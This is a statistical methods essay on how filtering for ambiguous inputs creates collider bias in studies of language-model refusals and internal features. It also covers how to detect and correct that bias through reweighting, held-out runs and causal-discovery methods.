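In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied which sentences in a chain of thought determine a model's answer. They gave a reasoning model 1,000 mathematics problems, ten times each, and chose ten challenging ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. A long problem with easy steps and a short problem with one hard step may both have a middling solve rate, so the longer problems selected this way would tend to have easier steps. A study that used these problems to compare the effects of length and step difficulty would face all the distortions that come from selecting a middle band of solve rates.

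Bogdan and colleagues instead made their comparisons within each problem. They produced one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each problem, then sampled 100 continuations with a sentence in place and another 100 from just before it. From the second set, they kept only the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning, and they compared the answers between the two sets. Sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty changed the answers more than sentences that carried out calculations.

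Choosing problems by solve rate can't create such a difference through false dependence, because the new continuations were not part of the selection. But it does limit the result to problems of middling difficulty. The model may, for instance, recover from a bad plan on a problem it always solves.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* also selected prompts by how much their outcomes varied, then compared new continuations of the same prompt. A study of refusal can therefore select prompts by the model's score and still measure without bias what varies between runs of the same prompt. Comparing different prompts with one another would bring back the collider bias.

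### Selecting by a different score

Selecting inputs by the model's own score weakens each feature's measured link with the decision, and selecting by a different score can reverse that link. The toy model's two independent features are naming a weapon (X₁) and asking for instructions (X₂), each with variance 1. Suppose the model under study has a decision score of S = X₁ + 2X₂, while another model weights the features equally, with a score of X₁ + X₂. Across all requests, X₁ has a covariance of +1 with S.

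If we keep only requests on which the other model is exactly undecided (X₁ + X₂ = 0), then X₂ = −X₁, so S = X₁ − 2X₁ = −X₁. The filter also halves the variance of X₁, so the covariance of X₁ and S is −½. For example, a request with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = −1 scores −1, and the model under study refuses it 27% of the time. A request with X₁ = −1 and X₂ = 1 scores +1, and the model refuses it 73% of the time. Among these requests, naming a weapon appears to prevent refusals, even though it raises the score of any request.

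The reversal doesn't require an exact tie. For a filter score with weights vᵢ and variance ratio k′, the general formula for selection on one variable gives

cov(Xᵢ, S among kept inputs) = wᵢ − (1 − k′) vᵢ (Σ vⱼwⱼ)/|v|²

The table gives the values calculated for the example.

| Requests kept, by the other model's score | Covariance of X₁ with S | Covariance of X₂ with S |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 2.00 |
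| Within 1 standard deviation of the threshold | −0.06 | 0.94 |
| Middle half | −0.29 | 0.71 |
| Within 0.25 standard deviations | −0.47 | 0.53 |
| Exactly at the threshold | −0.50 | 0.50 |

This kind of reversal occurs in a very narrow band whenever all the weights are positive and the two scores weight the features in different proportions. A feature's covariance changes sign if its ratio wᵢ/vᵢ is below a weighted average of that ratio over all features, and when the ratios differ, at least one must be below the average. The reversed covariances are tiny if the two scores are nearly identical. If the filter uses the model's own score, all the ratios are equal and every covariance shrinks towards zero without changing sign.

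Selecting inputs that people find ambiguous can also make a feature the model ignores correlate with its decision. Suppose people judge requests by how plainly they name a weapon and how rude they are, weighting the two equally, while the model considers only the weapon. Across all requests, rudeness is unrelated to refusal. But among requests that people find exactly borderline, the ruder ones name weapons less plainly, so rudeness has a covariance of −½ with the model's score. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model is more lenient towards rude users.

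Fitting both features together still recovers the true weights, provided that the band is wide enough for the features not to determine each other.

A person's judgement can differ from a model's in its threshold as well as its weights. For *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) prepared 300 requests at five levels of harm, with Level 3 meant to be borderline and Level 4 likely harmful. Gondil reports a refusal rate of 0.3% for Level 3 and 57% for Level 4. A researcher who selected the requests labelled borderline would therefore have almost no refusals to study.

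### Selecting by a few samples

Researchers often can't read a model's score directly, so they send each prompt several times and count the refusals. Suppose they send each prompt ten times and keep those with four to six refusals. A prompt with a true refusal rate of 50% has a 66% chance of being kept, but a prompt with a true refusal rate of 20% also has a 12% chance. If the 20% prompts are six times as common, they make up just over half of the kept sample.

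This noise does little to reduce the collider problem. The chance of keeping a prompt still depends on its features through the score, so the earlier formulas apply. If the scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, only 42% of the kept prompts have a true refusal rate between 40% and 60%. Two equally weighted features still have a correlation of −0.93 among the kept prompts, compared with −0.99 if the researcher could select by the true rate. The noise widens the band of kept scores and blurs its edges, but the band is still narrow compared with the full range.

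Analysing the same ten responses used to select the prompts adds another bias. A prompt with a true refusal rate of 20% is kept only if it gets unusually many refusals by chance, and the researcher then uses that inflated count in the analysis. If a feature raises the refusal rate from 20% to 50%, the kept prompts without it average 4.3 refusals in the original ten responses, and those with it average 5. The true difference of 30 percentage points therefore appears to be 7. A logistic regression on those responses would give the feature a weight of 0.28 instead of the true 1.39.

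Ten new responses to each kept prompt would again average 20% and 50% refusals, because the chance variation that got a prompt through the filter doesn't affect new responses. New responses don't remove the false dependence between prompt features, though, because that comes from the choice of prompts. Whether prompts were selected on their features or on the outcomes themselves matters most when a researcher has measured every relevant feature, because the weights in a joint fit are then correct only if the selection was on features.

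Some comparisons remain unbiased even when the responses used to select the prompts are reused in the analysis. Suppose the researcher records a property of each chain of thought and compares its average in the refused and answered runs of the same prompt. The filter depends only on the number of refusals, so the chains that led to refusal are still a fair sample of all such chains for that prompt, and likewise for answers. The comparison is therefore unbiased, although the refusal rate estimated from the same responses is biased.

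Luck can also make a prompt's outcomes look more consistent than they are. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* selected only prompts whose outcomes barely vary once the chain of thought is fixed. If each reply either refuses or complies, the five replies from each of the five chains must agree. But if each chain left a 10% chance of the opposite outcome, the replies would still agree within every chain 7% of the time. For some selected prompts, the chain may therefore determine the outcome less than it appears to. The study drew new continuations for its main analysis, so that analysis did not rely on the lucky replies.

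### Can models predict their own refusals?

Gondil's study shows what can happen when a researcher groups inputs by a few responses and then analyses those same responses. Gondil asked Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B whether they would refuse each request, then sent the request in a new conversation and classified the reply. Each of the 300 requests had three wordings, which gave 900 predictions for each model except Llama, which had somewhat more.

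The study uses *sensitivity*, written d′, to measure how well a model's predictions match its behaviour. The hit rate is how often a model predicted refusal for requests it went on to refuse, and the false alarm rate is how often it predicted refusal for requests it answered. d′ is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, after each is converted to the matching point on the standard normal curve. It is zero if the predictions are unrelated to behaviour, and was between 2.4 and 3.5 for the four models overall.

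Gondil then grouped the requests by how often each model had refused them. Models refused "leaning safe" requests 20% to 40% of the time and "leaning harmful" requests 60% to 80% of the time. In these groups d′ was between 0.5 and 2.1, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 for clear requests. It fell most for GPT-5.2, from 1.78 for safe requests to 0.51 for those leaning safe. Gondil also found that each model had at most one request with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concluded that models' behaviour is rarely truly ambiguous.

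With three wordings and one response to each, an empty range between 40% and 60% doesn't support that conclusion, because a request can only have a refusal rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Even if every response had a 50% chance of being a refusal, about three quarters of the requests would land in the two leaning groups (33% and 67%), and the rest would look clear (0% or 100%).

The only exception was a question to Sonnet 4.5 about chemical ratios in explosives. A rate of 50% requires an even number of responses. Some responses may be missing, since the counts for the four models add up to 3,770 but the study reports a total of 3,754. Llama also had extra wordings for some requests.

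The data don't show that ambiguity is common. GPT-5.2's responses disagreed across wordings for 75 of the 300 requests. One hundred requests with a 50% chance of refusal on each wording would produce 75 disagreements on average, but so could a larger number of requests with refusal rates closer to 0% or 100%, or requests whose wordings differ in how harmful they seem.

Range restriction could explain the whole fall in sensitivity. In the leaning-safe group, exactly one of a request's three responses was a refusal. If the wording made no difference, even a model that predicted its refusal probability for each request perfectly couldn't predict which of the three responses would be the refusal, because that would be chance. Its predictions would be the same for the refused response as for the two answered ones, so the hit rate and the false alarm rate would be equal and d′ would be zero.

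The observed values are above zero, which suggests that the models detect some differences between wordings. Accuracy supports this for the two Claude models, which scored 75.0% and 77.8% in the leaning-safe group. Always predicting an answer would be right for 66.7% of responses there, and GPT-5.2 scored 66.0%. Gondil acknowledges that the fall reflects real variability in the models' decisions and isn't in itself a failure of self-knowledge.

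The figures for clear requests have a different problem. With three responses per request, the safe group contains no refusals, so the hit rate is undefined. Gondil's correction for extreme rates adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of refusals, which makes the hit rate 50% whatever the model predicted. d′ then depends only on false alarms. GPT-5.2 was right about 96.4% of safe responses, which implies a d′ of about 1.80, close to the reported 1.78. The reported fall from 1.78 to 0.51 therefore seems to compare a measure of false alarms with a measure of sensitivity.

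Studies with more samples haven't settled how common ambiguous prompts are. Larsen reports that 7.9% of prompts were highly unstable, meaning that the most common of three labels applied to only 40% to 60% of a prompt's 20 responses. But a prompt can meet this criterion with few refusals. In one of Larsen's examples, a model refused twice, partly complied 11 times and fully complied seven times.

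Kortukov and colleagues found that between 23% and 88% of prompts produced more than one outcome in ten samples, depending on the model and the behaviour. Many of these prompts could still have been far from even, because a prompt with a 5% chance of the rarer outcome has a 40% chance of producing it at least once in ten samples. Finding out how many prompts have refusal rates between 40% and 60% would take far more samples of each, because the standard error of an estimated refusal rate near one half is 16 percentage points with ten samples and 5 with a hundred.

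## How can the bias be detected in a given study?

Most ways of detecting the bias compare the inputs that the filter kept with those it discarded, so a researcher needs to save the features and decision scores of every input. Without the data on discarded inputs, the researcher can't tell how much the filter changed the correlations between features.

### Predicting the change for each pair

The covariance formula for kept inputs predicts how much the filter should change the correlation between any two features. Suppose a researcher has 5,000 requests with scores of

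S = 2X₁ + 2X₂ + R

X₁ and X₂ again stand for naming a weapon and asking for instructions. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation across all requests is 0.10. R is everything the researcher didn't measure. It is independent of both features and has a variance of 7.2, which gives the score a variance of 16. All the variables are normally distributed. The figures are invented or calculated from these assumptions.

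The band from −1 to 1 keeps about 990 requests, with k at 0.021. Each feature has a covariance of 2 + 2 × 0.10 = 2.2 with the score. The formula then gives, for the band,

covariance = 0.10 − 0.979 × 2.2²/16 = −0.196

variance of each feature = 1 − 0.979 × 2.2²/16 = 0.704

correlation = −0.196/0.704 = −0.28

If the researcher finds a correlation of about −0.28 in the band, the filter is enough to explain why a weak positive correlation became negative. The standard error is about 0.03, so −0.25 would also fit the prediction, but −0.50 or 0.05 would not.

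A single pair of features can match the prediction by luck, so the researcher can plot the observed change against the predicted change for every pair (4,950 pairs for 100 features). If the filter is responsible, the points should scatter around a line with a slope of about 1, even if most of the changes are too small to detect individually.

A correlation with the sign expected from selection bias is only weak evidence of that bias, because the correlation would also be negative if the model's weapon detector really suppressed its instruction detector. For features that are either present or absent, including sparse ones, counting is more reliable than the covariance formula. Nguyen and colleagues show that two independent features have an odds ratio of p₀₀p₁₁/(p₁₀p₀₁) among the kept inputs, where each p is the chance of keeping an input with that combination of features. If the features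 were already associated, selection multiplies their original odds ratio by the same quantity.

Suppose 4,000 requests have neither feature, 2,000 have only the first, 2,000 have only the second and 2,000 have both. The odds ratio between the features is 2. A filter that keeps 10% of the requests with neither or both, and 40% of those with exactly one, leaves 400, 800, 800 and 200. This multiplies the odds ratio by 0.1²/0.4², or 1/16, so it falls to 1/8. The same arithmetic works for any filter. It gives the exact change in the odds ratio, but it can't show whether the features also interact in some special way near the threshold.

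### Widening and moving the band

Dependence created by the filter should weaken as the band widens. In the example, the predicted correlation is −0.28 for scores within 1 of the threshold, −0.15 within 4, 0.03 within 8, and 0.10 when the researcher keeps everything. The comparison has to include wide bands. Narrowing the band from 1 to 0.5 either side of the threshold moves the correlation only from −0.28 to −0.29, because k is already close to zero. A researcher who tried only those two bands might conclude from the stable result that the filter was harmless.

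A real interaction would also weaken in a wider band if it occurred only near the threshold, because the extra inputs would dilute it. Moving the band helps to separate the two explanations. If k stays the same, the filter creates about the same correlation wherever the band sits, whereas an interaction specific to close decisions should disappear away from the threshold. For bell-shaped scores, narrow bands of equal width have nearly equal k. For other distributions, the researcher can adjust each band's width until the kept scores have the same variance.

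The table applies this to the example. The last two columns are invented results from two studies.

| Scores kept | Requests kept | Predicted correlation | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to −3 | 605 | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.27 |
| −1 to 1 | 987 | −0.28 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| 3 to 5 | 605 | −0.28 | −0.29 | −0.31 |
| 7 to 9 | 139 | −0.28 | −0.21 | −0.24 |

The filter explains all of the correlations in Study A. In Study B it explains the correlations away from the threshold, but the correlation of −0.50 at the threshold differs from the predicted value by far more than sampling error, so something else must also affect the result when the model is undecided. The researcher should look at the difference between the observed and predicted correlations, because the filter alone produces some correlation in all four bands.

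Bands far from the threshold contain few inputs, and those inputs may concern different topics. With sparse features, the correlation the filter creates can also shrink as the band moves away from the threshold, as shown earlier, so a shrinking correlation is not evidence of a real interaction.

### Finding features that the filter removed

Correlations can't reveal a feature that never occurs in the band. A researcher can find such features by tabulating how often each feature is active, and how much it varies, inside and outside the band. Ordinary graded features should lose some of their variance inside the band, and those in the example keep 70% of it. A feature that is common outside the band and almost absent inside it may be decisive, like the mention of a nerve agent.

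Rare features can also be missing by chance. A feature that is active on one input in a thousand has a 41% chance of not appearing among 900 randomly chosen inputs. If an autoencoder had 10,000 such features, about 4,100 would be missing even without bias. The researcher can allow for this by counting how many features are missing from random samples of the same size drawn from all the inputs. The table also misses gated features. Counting pairs of features can help by showing which combinations are absent from the band, but many pairs are too rare to count.

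Some features should become more common in the band. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) identifies autoencoder features associated with a model's uncertainty. Using three of them from a single layer to decide when the model should abstain worked much better than giving the model an "I don't know" option. A filter for ambiguous inputs probably selects inputs on which such features are active, so their frequency in the band is weak evidence of what they contribute to any particular decision.

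### Rebuilding the filter on shuffled features

The covariance formula assumes well-behaved distributions, but a simulation can use the features' actual distributions. The researcher uses all the inputs to fit a *surrogate*, a simple model that predicts the score from the measured features. They then separately shuffle each feature's values across inputs, which preserves each feature's distribution but removes any relation between features. For each shuffled input, they calculate the surrogate's score, add a randomly chosen prediction error from the original fit, and apply the same filter. Any correlation between features among the kept inputs, when averaged over many shuffles, comes from the filter.

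In the example, this procedure gives a correlation of −0.35. The correlation in the real band is weaker, at −0.28, because the features originally had a correlation of 0.10, which shuffling removed. If the simulation left out the prediction errors, it would give −0.92, because the two measured features would make up the whole score and would have to cancel each other almost completely. The researcher would then greatly overestimate the artefact.

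The simulation also works for sparse features and for filters that count refusals, if the researcher simulates the refusals too. Its weakness is that the simulated filter keeps the wrong inputs if the surrogate lacks a gate or an interaction that the model has. Shuffling can also create impossible inputs, such as a request that mentions a rifle but no weapon.

### Selecting with one set of runs and analysing another

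When a researcher selects prompts by their sampled outcomes, they can use fresh runs to check whether luck in those samples affected the result. They might run each prompt 20 times, select prompts using the first ten runs, and analyse each set of ten separately. If a feature's effect on the refusal rate differs clearly between the two sets, as in the earlier example, reusing the first ten runs for the analysis has biased the result.

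The two sets can agree even when there is false dependence between prompt features, because new runs don't remove that dependence. If the researcher selected prompts by log-odds read directly from the model, sampling luck didn't affect the selection, so the two analyses should agree however badly the band distorts the features.

### Features that really exclude each other

Two features may rarely be active together because the things they represent rarely occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), a study of errors in sparse autoencoders, notes that negative correlations are common in language and gives Harry Potter and French poetry as an example. A real negative correlation should appear in the full sample as well as among the uncertain inputs, so comparing the two usually identifies it.

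The comparison is harder when features are rare. Two features that are each active on 1% of inputs have a correlation of only −0.01 even if they never occur together. Counting overlaps in the band doesn't help either, because 900 kept inputs would probably contain none even if the features were independent. The researcher needs tens of thousands of inputs to tell whether the features exclude each other or are independent.

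### Features that the autoencoder separates

A sparse autoencoder can also make related concepts look mutually exclusive. Training rewards it for reconstructing the model's activations with few active features, which researchers often call *latents*. If one concept implies another, activating a latent for each is wasteful. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) illustrates the resulting problem, called *feature absorption*, with India and Asia. Any text about India is also about Asia, so the autoencoder may learn one latent for India and another for Asia except India. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes systematic gaps in the general latent wherever a more specific latent can activate instead.

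Suppose 20% of requests mention a weapon and a quarter of those mention a rifle. The two concepts then have a correlation of +0.46. If the rifle latent absorbs its share of the weapon latent, the rifle latent is active on 5% of requests, the weapon latent is active on a separate 15%, and their correlation is −0.10 (calculated from these invented frequencies). A researcher could mistake this negative correlation for competition between the two features, but it would appear whether or not the analysis was restricted to a band of inputs the model is unsure about.

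A *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from the model's activations, can reveal absorption. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test that uses inputs on which the probe detects the concept but the concept's main latent is inactive. If another latent is active on such an input and points in nearly the same direction as the probe, the test counts that latent as having absorbed the concept. For the weapon latent, the researcher would check whether a weapon probe still responds to requests about rifles.

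*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" in a second sense, for cases where a parent concept and its children, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, collapse into one shared direction. If m children are active, each differs from the shared direction by an amount α, and each active latent adds a penalty of λ to the autoencoder's loss, then sharing one latent gives a lower loss than using a separate latent for each child when λ exceeds α²m/(m − 1). This threshold is 2α² for two active children and 1.25α² for five. In synthetic data, the switch came within 15% of the predicted point in all 30 tested settings. This kind of absorption would hide differences between features instead of making them look exclusive.

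Other properties of autoencoders create dependence. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that a common form of sparsity penalty makes features compete, because each must improve the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty for activating it. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes a method in which features with overlapping directions suppress one another while the autoencoder computes which are active. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that autoencoders with too few latents can mix correlated features together.

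These effects don't depend on the band as long as the autoencoder was trained on a broad range of text. Training it only on ambiguous inputs could be worse. In a toy model with five features, *Sparse but Wrong* found that autoencoders with too few active latents mixed negative components of one feature into the latents for features negatively correlated with it. The same could happen with negative correlations that a band creates. Applying the latents to the full sample would not then remove the bias, because the latents themselves would be biased.

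### False edges in causal discovery

Causal-discovery algorithms try to work out from data which variables affect which. Many start by connecting every pair of variables and then delete a connection, or *edge*, if the pair is independent once some set of other variables is held fixed. In the band, naming a weapon and asking for instructions remain dependent whatever other features the researcher holds fixed, so the edge between them stays. The widely used PC algorithm assumes no selection, and Armen and Evans say it isn't appropriate for selected data.

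Experiments on selected cases can also mislead these algorithms. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) describes a hypothetical trial that measures blood glucose and hearing. The two are independent in the population, and each is spread evenly from 1 to 2. Both contribute to Alzheimer's disease, and the trial enrols only patients whose two values add up to at least 3. A treatment then lowers everyone's glucose by 0.5.

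The treatment doesn't change anyone's hearing, but it changes the relation between hearing and glucose. Before treatment, patients with a glucose level of 1.25 have hearing values between 1.75 and 2. Afterwards, those at 1.25 are the patients who started at 1.75, whose hearing values range from 1.25 to 2. (The paper prints 1.5 as the lower limit, but its enrolment rule gives 1.25.) Acting on an effect leaves its cause unchanged but alters how the two are related, so standard algorithms for experimental data would infer that hearing affects glucose.

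Steering a model's features on prompts already selected for ambiguity has the same structure. *When Selection Meets Intervention* proposes an algorithm that accounts for this selection by modelling each case as it was before the intervention, when the selection took place. A simpler test is to dampen the weapon feature on the kept requests. The instruction feature should rise if the weapon feature really suppresses it, and should stay the same if the band created their correlation. The test needs the instruction feature to be in a later layer, where the change can reach it.

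The best-known algorithm that allows for selection is FCI, which *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) dates to 1995. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Spirtes, Meek and Richardson, 2013) gives conditions under which a researcher can reliably conclude that one variable affects another, or that it doesn't, even when there may be both hidden variables and selection. FCI does this by drawing weaker conclusions. *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2012) explains that when selection is possible, an arrow from A to B means roughly that A causes B or that A causes a hidden selection variable.

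Some uses of FCI lack this protection. Rules R5 to R7 deal only with the undirected edges that selection can produce, so researchers who worry only about hidden common causes may omit them. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) omits them because it assumes no selection bias. FCI without these rules would be the wrong choice for a study that analyses only ambiguous inputs.

If a band makes every pair of measured features dependent, even the full FCI algorithm connects every pair and can't determine the direction of any edge. This avoids a false claim about which feature acts on which, but it doesn't identify the band as the reason for the dependence. Mistakes in early independence tests also spread through the later steps, according to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, which is a concern when the band leaves little data.

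Newer methods address narrower problems. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2026) presents a method that looks only for the direct causes and effects of one chosen variable, which is close to what a researcher studying a single decision wants. *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (2024) shows that, under its assumptions, a method for sequences can distinguish pairs of variables linked by selection from pairs in which one variable directly affects the other.

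### What a band leaves unchanged

*Causal Discovery Under Hard Selection Bias* (Qiu, Montagna and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a sharp cutoff multiplies the density of the data inside the kept region by a constant, which leaves the slopes and curvature of the log-density unchanged. If two features are independent, a change in one doesn't alter the slope of the log-density with respect to the other, and this remains true inside the kept region. The false correlation between them comes entirely from the shape of the region's edges.

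In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, selection keeps only cases in which the sum of a variable and one of its causes lies within a fixed distance of zero. The existing algorithm NoGAM fails there because it relies on regression residuals, which this selection distorts. Qiu and colleagues' method, CHess, uses the curvature of the log-density instead.

They tested it on simulated data, keeping only cases with high values of a random weighted sum of all the variables. Every method received 1,000 cases, so differences in sample size couldn't explain the results. They scored the recovered arrows with F1, which combines the share of reported arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found. A perfect score is 1. With five variables, keeping the top 10% lowered NoGAM's score from 0.81 to 0.40 and the score of DirectLiNGAM, another method, from 0.99 to 0.64. The score of one version of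 CHess fell from 0.90 to 0.76.

CHess would not solve the problem for the toy refusal model, because it can't determine directions when all relations are linear and all variables are normally distributed, as they are in that model. It also requires a filter with a sharp boundary in the measured variables. If unmeasured features contribute to the score, two requests with the same measured features can fall on opposite sides of the boundary, which makes the cutoff gradual and changes the curvature. Qiu and colleagues add that the curvature is hard to estimate when the filter discards most of the data.

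### Direct evidence from language models

No published study appears to have measured how filtering for ambiguous inputs changes the correlations among a language model's internal features, or the measured links between those features and the model's decisions. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) is about the selection of training data. McMilin argues that such selection can teach a model that two things are related when they are independent in the real world. The model learns that bias during training, whereas filtering for ambiguous inputs introduces bias into the researcher's analysis.

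The closest test concerns *circuits*, the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models distinguish living from non-living things. It first searched for each model's circuit using prompts on which that model succeeded, then repeated the search with 3,076 prompts on which all four succeeded. The ranking of the circuit's connections stayed mostly the same. This is mildly reassuring about filtering by success, but both searches used prompts on which the models did especially well. The study didn't compare filtered with unfiltered inputs or measure dependence between features.

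Other work suggests that the choice of inputs can matter a good deal. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that adding, removing or replacing a few equivalent examples can change a discovered circuit unpredictably. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) argues that any interpretation of a neuron describes its behaviour over a population of inputs that someone chose, and that researchers who use a few handwritten prompts seldom state those choices.

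In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. None of the ten papers in their main audit had a section for this, though six discussed some assumptions. They also found no such section in a second audit of 30 papers, but that audit used only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. They chose the papers deliberately, so the counts don't show how common the omission is. Their own list of assumptions for each method includes whether a circuit is complete and whether an autoencoder finds the model's true features, but not how the researcher selected the inputs.

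Some of the data needed to measure the bias directly may already exist. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* sampled a set of prompts and kept only the high-variance ones. Recording activations for all the sampled prompts would let someone compare every correlation before and after the filter.

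## How can the bias be corrected or avoided?

No reweighting of the kept inputs can undo a filter that keeps only a band. An input outside the band has no chance of selection, so no kept input can stand in for it. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derive the resulting error: a weighted average counts the contribution of every input that it could never draw as zero. For example, a researcher has 10,000 requests, 500 ambiguous and 9,500 clear, and the model refuses half of the ambiguous ones and 30% of the clear ones. The true refusal rate is 31%. Dividing the 250 refusals in the band by all 10,000 requests gives 2.5%, and dividing them by the 500 kept requests gives 50%. (Figures here without a named source are calculations from the toy model or from invented examples.)

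A researcher who has already thrown the clear inputs away can only replace them with assumptions. One who hasn't can keep some of them.

### Keeping some of the clear inputs

From the same 10,000 requests, the researcher could keep all 500 ambiguous ones and a random 5% of the 9,500 clear ones, which is 475. *Inverse-probability weighting* then multiplies each kept request's count by one over its chance of being kept. Each ambiguous request gets a weight of 1 and each clear one a weight of 20, so the 475 clear requests count as 9,500.

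Weighting each input by the inverse of its sampling probability removes the false dependence between features. In the earlier case, half of all requests name a weapon, half ask for instructions, and only those with exactly one of the two features fall in the band. Among 10,000 requests, each of the four combinations occurs 2,500 times. Keeping the whole band and 5% of the rest leaves 2,500 requests that only name a weapon, 2,500 that only ask for instructions, 125 that do neither and 125 that do both. The unweighted correlation is −0.90. Weighting each group of 125 by 20 restores it to 2,500, and the correlation returns to zero.

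Weighted regressions likewise estimate what the same regression would give on all the inputs. Sampling the clear requests also brings back decisive features. If 1,000 of 10,000 requests mention a nerve agent, the band in the earlier example would contain about three of them, and a 5% sample of the clear requests would add about 50.

Unequal weights make estimates of population averages less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 10,000² / (500 × 1² + 475 × 20²), or about 525, so the 975 kept requests estimate population averages about as precisely as 525 equally weighted ones would. A simple random sample of 975 would estimate those averages more precisely, but it would contain only about 49 ambiguous requests. The unequal sample keeps all 500 for anyone studying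 close calls.

The weights have to match the selection rule. Suppose the researcher sends each prompt ten times, keeps every prompt with four to six refusals and keeps 5% of the others. Each prompt's weight then depends on its observed number of refusals, not on its unknown true refusal rate. These weights also correct the bias from analysing the same ten responses that were used to select the prompts. For example, a prompt with a true refusal rate of 20% that gets four refusals by chance counts once, while kept prompts with the same true rate and fewer refusals count 20 times, which brings the average back to 20%.

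If recording the features takes little time or compute, the researcher can avoid the bias by analysing every input. Sampling is useful when each input takes more work, such as running a set of interventions or having a person read for an hour.

### Setting the lowest chance of selection

The weakest form of overlap requires only that every input's chance of selection be above zero. If some inputs have a very small chance, the few of them that are selected receive very large weights, which can still make a study's results unreliable.

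Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) give an example from opinion research in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*. They estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from a Pew Research Center survey while collecting answers from only some of the people. A model predicted each person's answer, and the sampling rule favoured people whose predicted chance of approving was close to one half. When they trained the model on little data, its uncertainty estimates were poor, and this rule gave noisier results than choosing people uniformly at random. The estimate was still unbiased, but its variance grew because the model was sometimes confident and wrong, so people with large prediction errors had small chances of selection.

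Their solution is to mix favoured and uniform sampling. They estimate how large the prediction errors are and search for the mixture with the lowest estimated variance, allowing for mistakes in the error estimates. If the search finds the best mixture, the result is, in large samples, at least as precise as either rule alone. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed mixture with 30% uniform sampling. Every input then keeps at least 30% of the chance of selection it would have under uniform sampling, so no weight can exceed about 3.3 times the uniform weight. Mixing the rules before drawing the sample keeps the weights correct, whereas capping large weights afterwards would bring back some of the bias.

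For statistics that compare pairs of inputs, Wang and colleagues show that each pair must be weighted by the product of its two inputs' weights. Kendall's tau, for instance, measures how often two features rank a pair of inputs in the same order. In the example above, a pair of clear requests would count 400 times as much as a pair of ambiguous ones. Wang and colleagues reduce the resulting noise by dividing by the total weight of the pairs drawn instead of the known number of pairs. The ordinary correlation coefficient doesn't need pair weights because it can be computed from weighted averages over single inputs.

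A model's predictions can recover some of the lost precision. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) describes a method that collects labels mainly where a predictive model is uncertain and relies on its predictions elsewhere, with corrections that keep the confidence intervals valid. Suppose a language model checks all 10,000 requests for weapons and flags 30%, while a person checks only the 975 sampled ones. If the person's weighted rate on those 975 is 4 percentage points below the language model's, the estimate is 26%. The language model's mistakes can widen the confidence interval, but they don't bias the estimate, because the person's checks are used to correct for them.

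### Local case-control sampling

Weighting corrects the bias but increases the variance of the estimates. Local case-control sampling avoids most of that increase when the goal is a logistic regression of the decision on the features. Fithian and Hastie propose this method for problems like the one in their oatmeal example. It has four steps.

1. Fit a rough *pilot model*, which gives each request x an estimated refusal probability p(x).
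2. Record the decision y, which is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, and keep the request with probability |y − p(x)|.
3. Fit an ordinary, unweighted logistic regression to the kept requests.
4. Add the pilot model's coefficients to the fitted ones.

In the second step, the researcher is more likely to keep a request if its outcome was surprising. The probability of keeping it is one minus the probability the pilot model gave that outcome. For example, if the pilot model gives a request a 95% chance of refusal, the researcher keeps it with probability 5% if the model refused and 95% if it answered. The table compares this method with sampling from a band from −1 to 1, for requests on which the pilot model is right.

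| Refusal probability | Kept by the band | Refusals kept | Answers kept | All requests kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 32% |
| 95% | 0% | 5% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 2% |

Both methods favour uncertain requests, but local case-control sampling still gives clear ones a chance of being selected, and that chance depends on the decision as well as the request. It discards most of the clear requests with the expected decision and keeps the exceptions.

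The fourth step corrects for this imbalance. Suppose 1,000 requests have identical features, and the pilot model predicts a 95% refusal rate for them when the true rate is 97%. On average, the researcher keeps 48.5 of the 970 refusals and 28.5 of the 30 answers, so the log-odds of refusal in the kept sample are 0.53. Adding the pilot model's log-odds of 2.94 gives 3.48, which corresponds to the true rate of 97%, so the pilot model's error cancels out.

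This cancellation works with any reasonable pilot model if the logistic regression has the right form. Han, Tan and colleagues (2016), in *Local Uncertainty Sampling for Large-Scale Multi-Class Logistic Regression*, prove a more general version. It allows any rule for keeping inputs, as long as the fit includes the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of keeping a refusal to the chance of keeping an answer. If the filter depends only on the request, the two chances are equal and the correction is zero. This agrees with the earlier result that a joint fit on the band recovers the true weights when the researcher has measured everything relevant.

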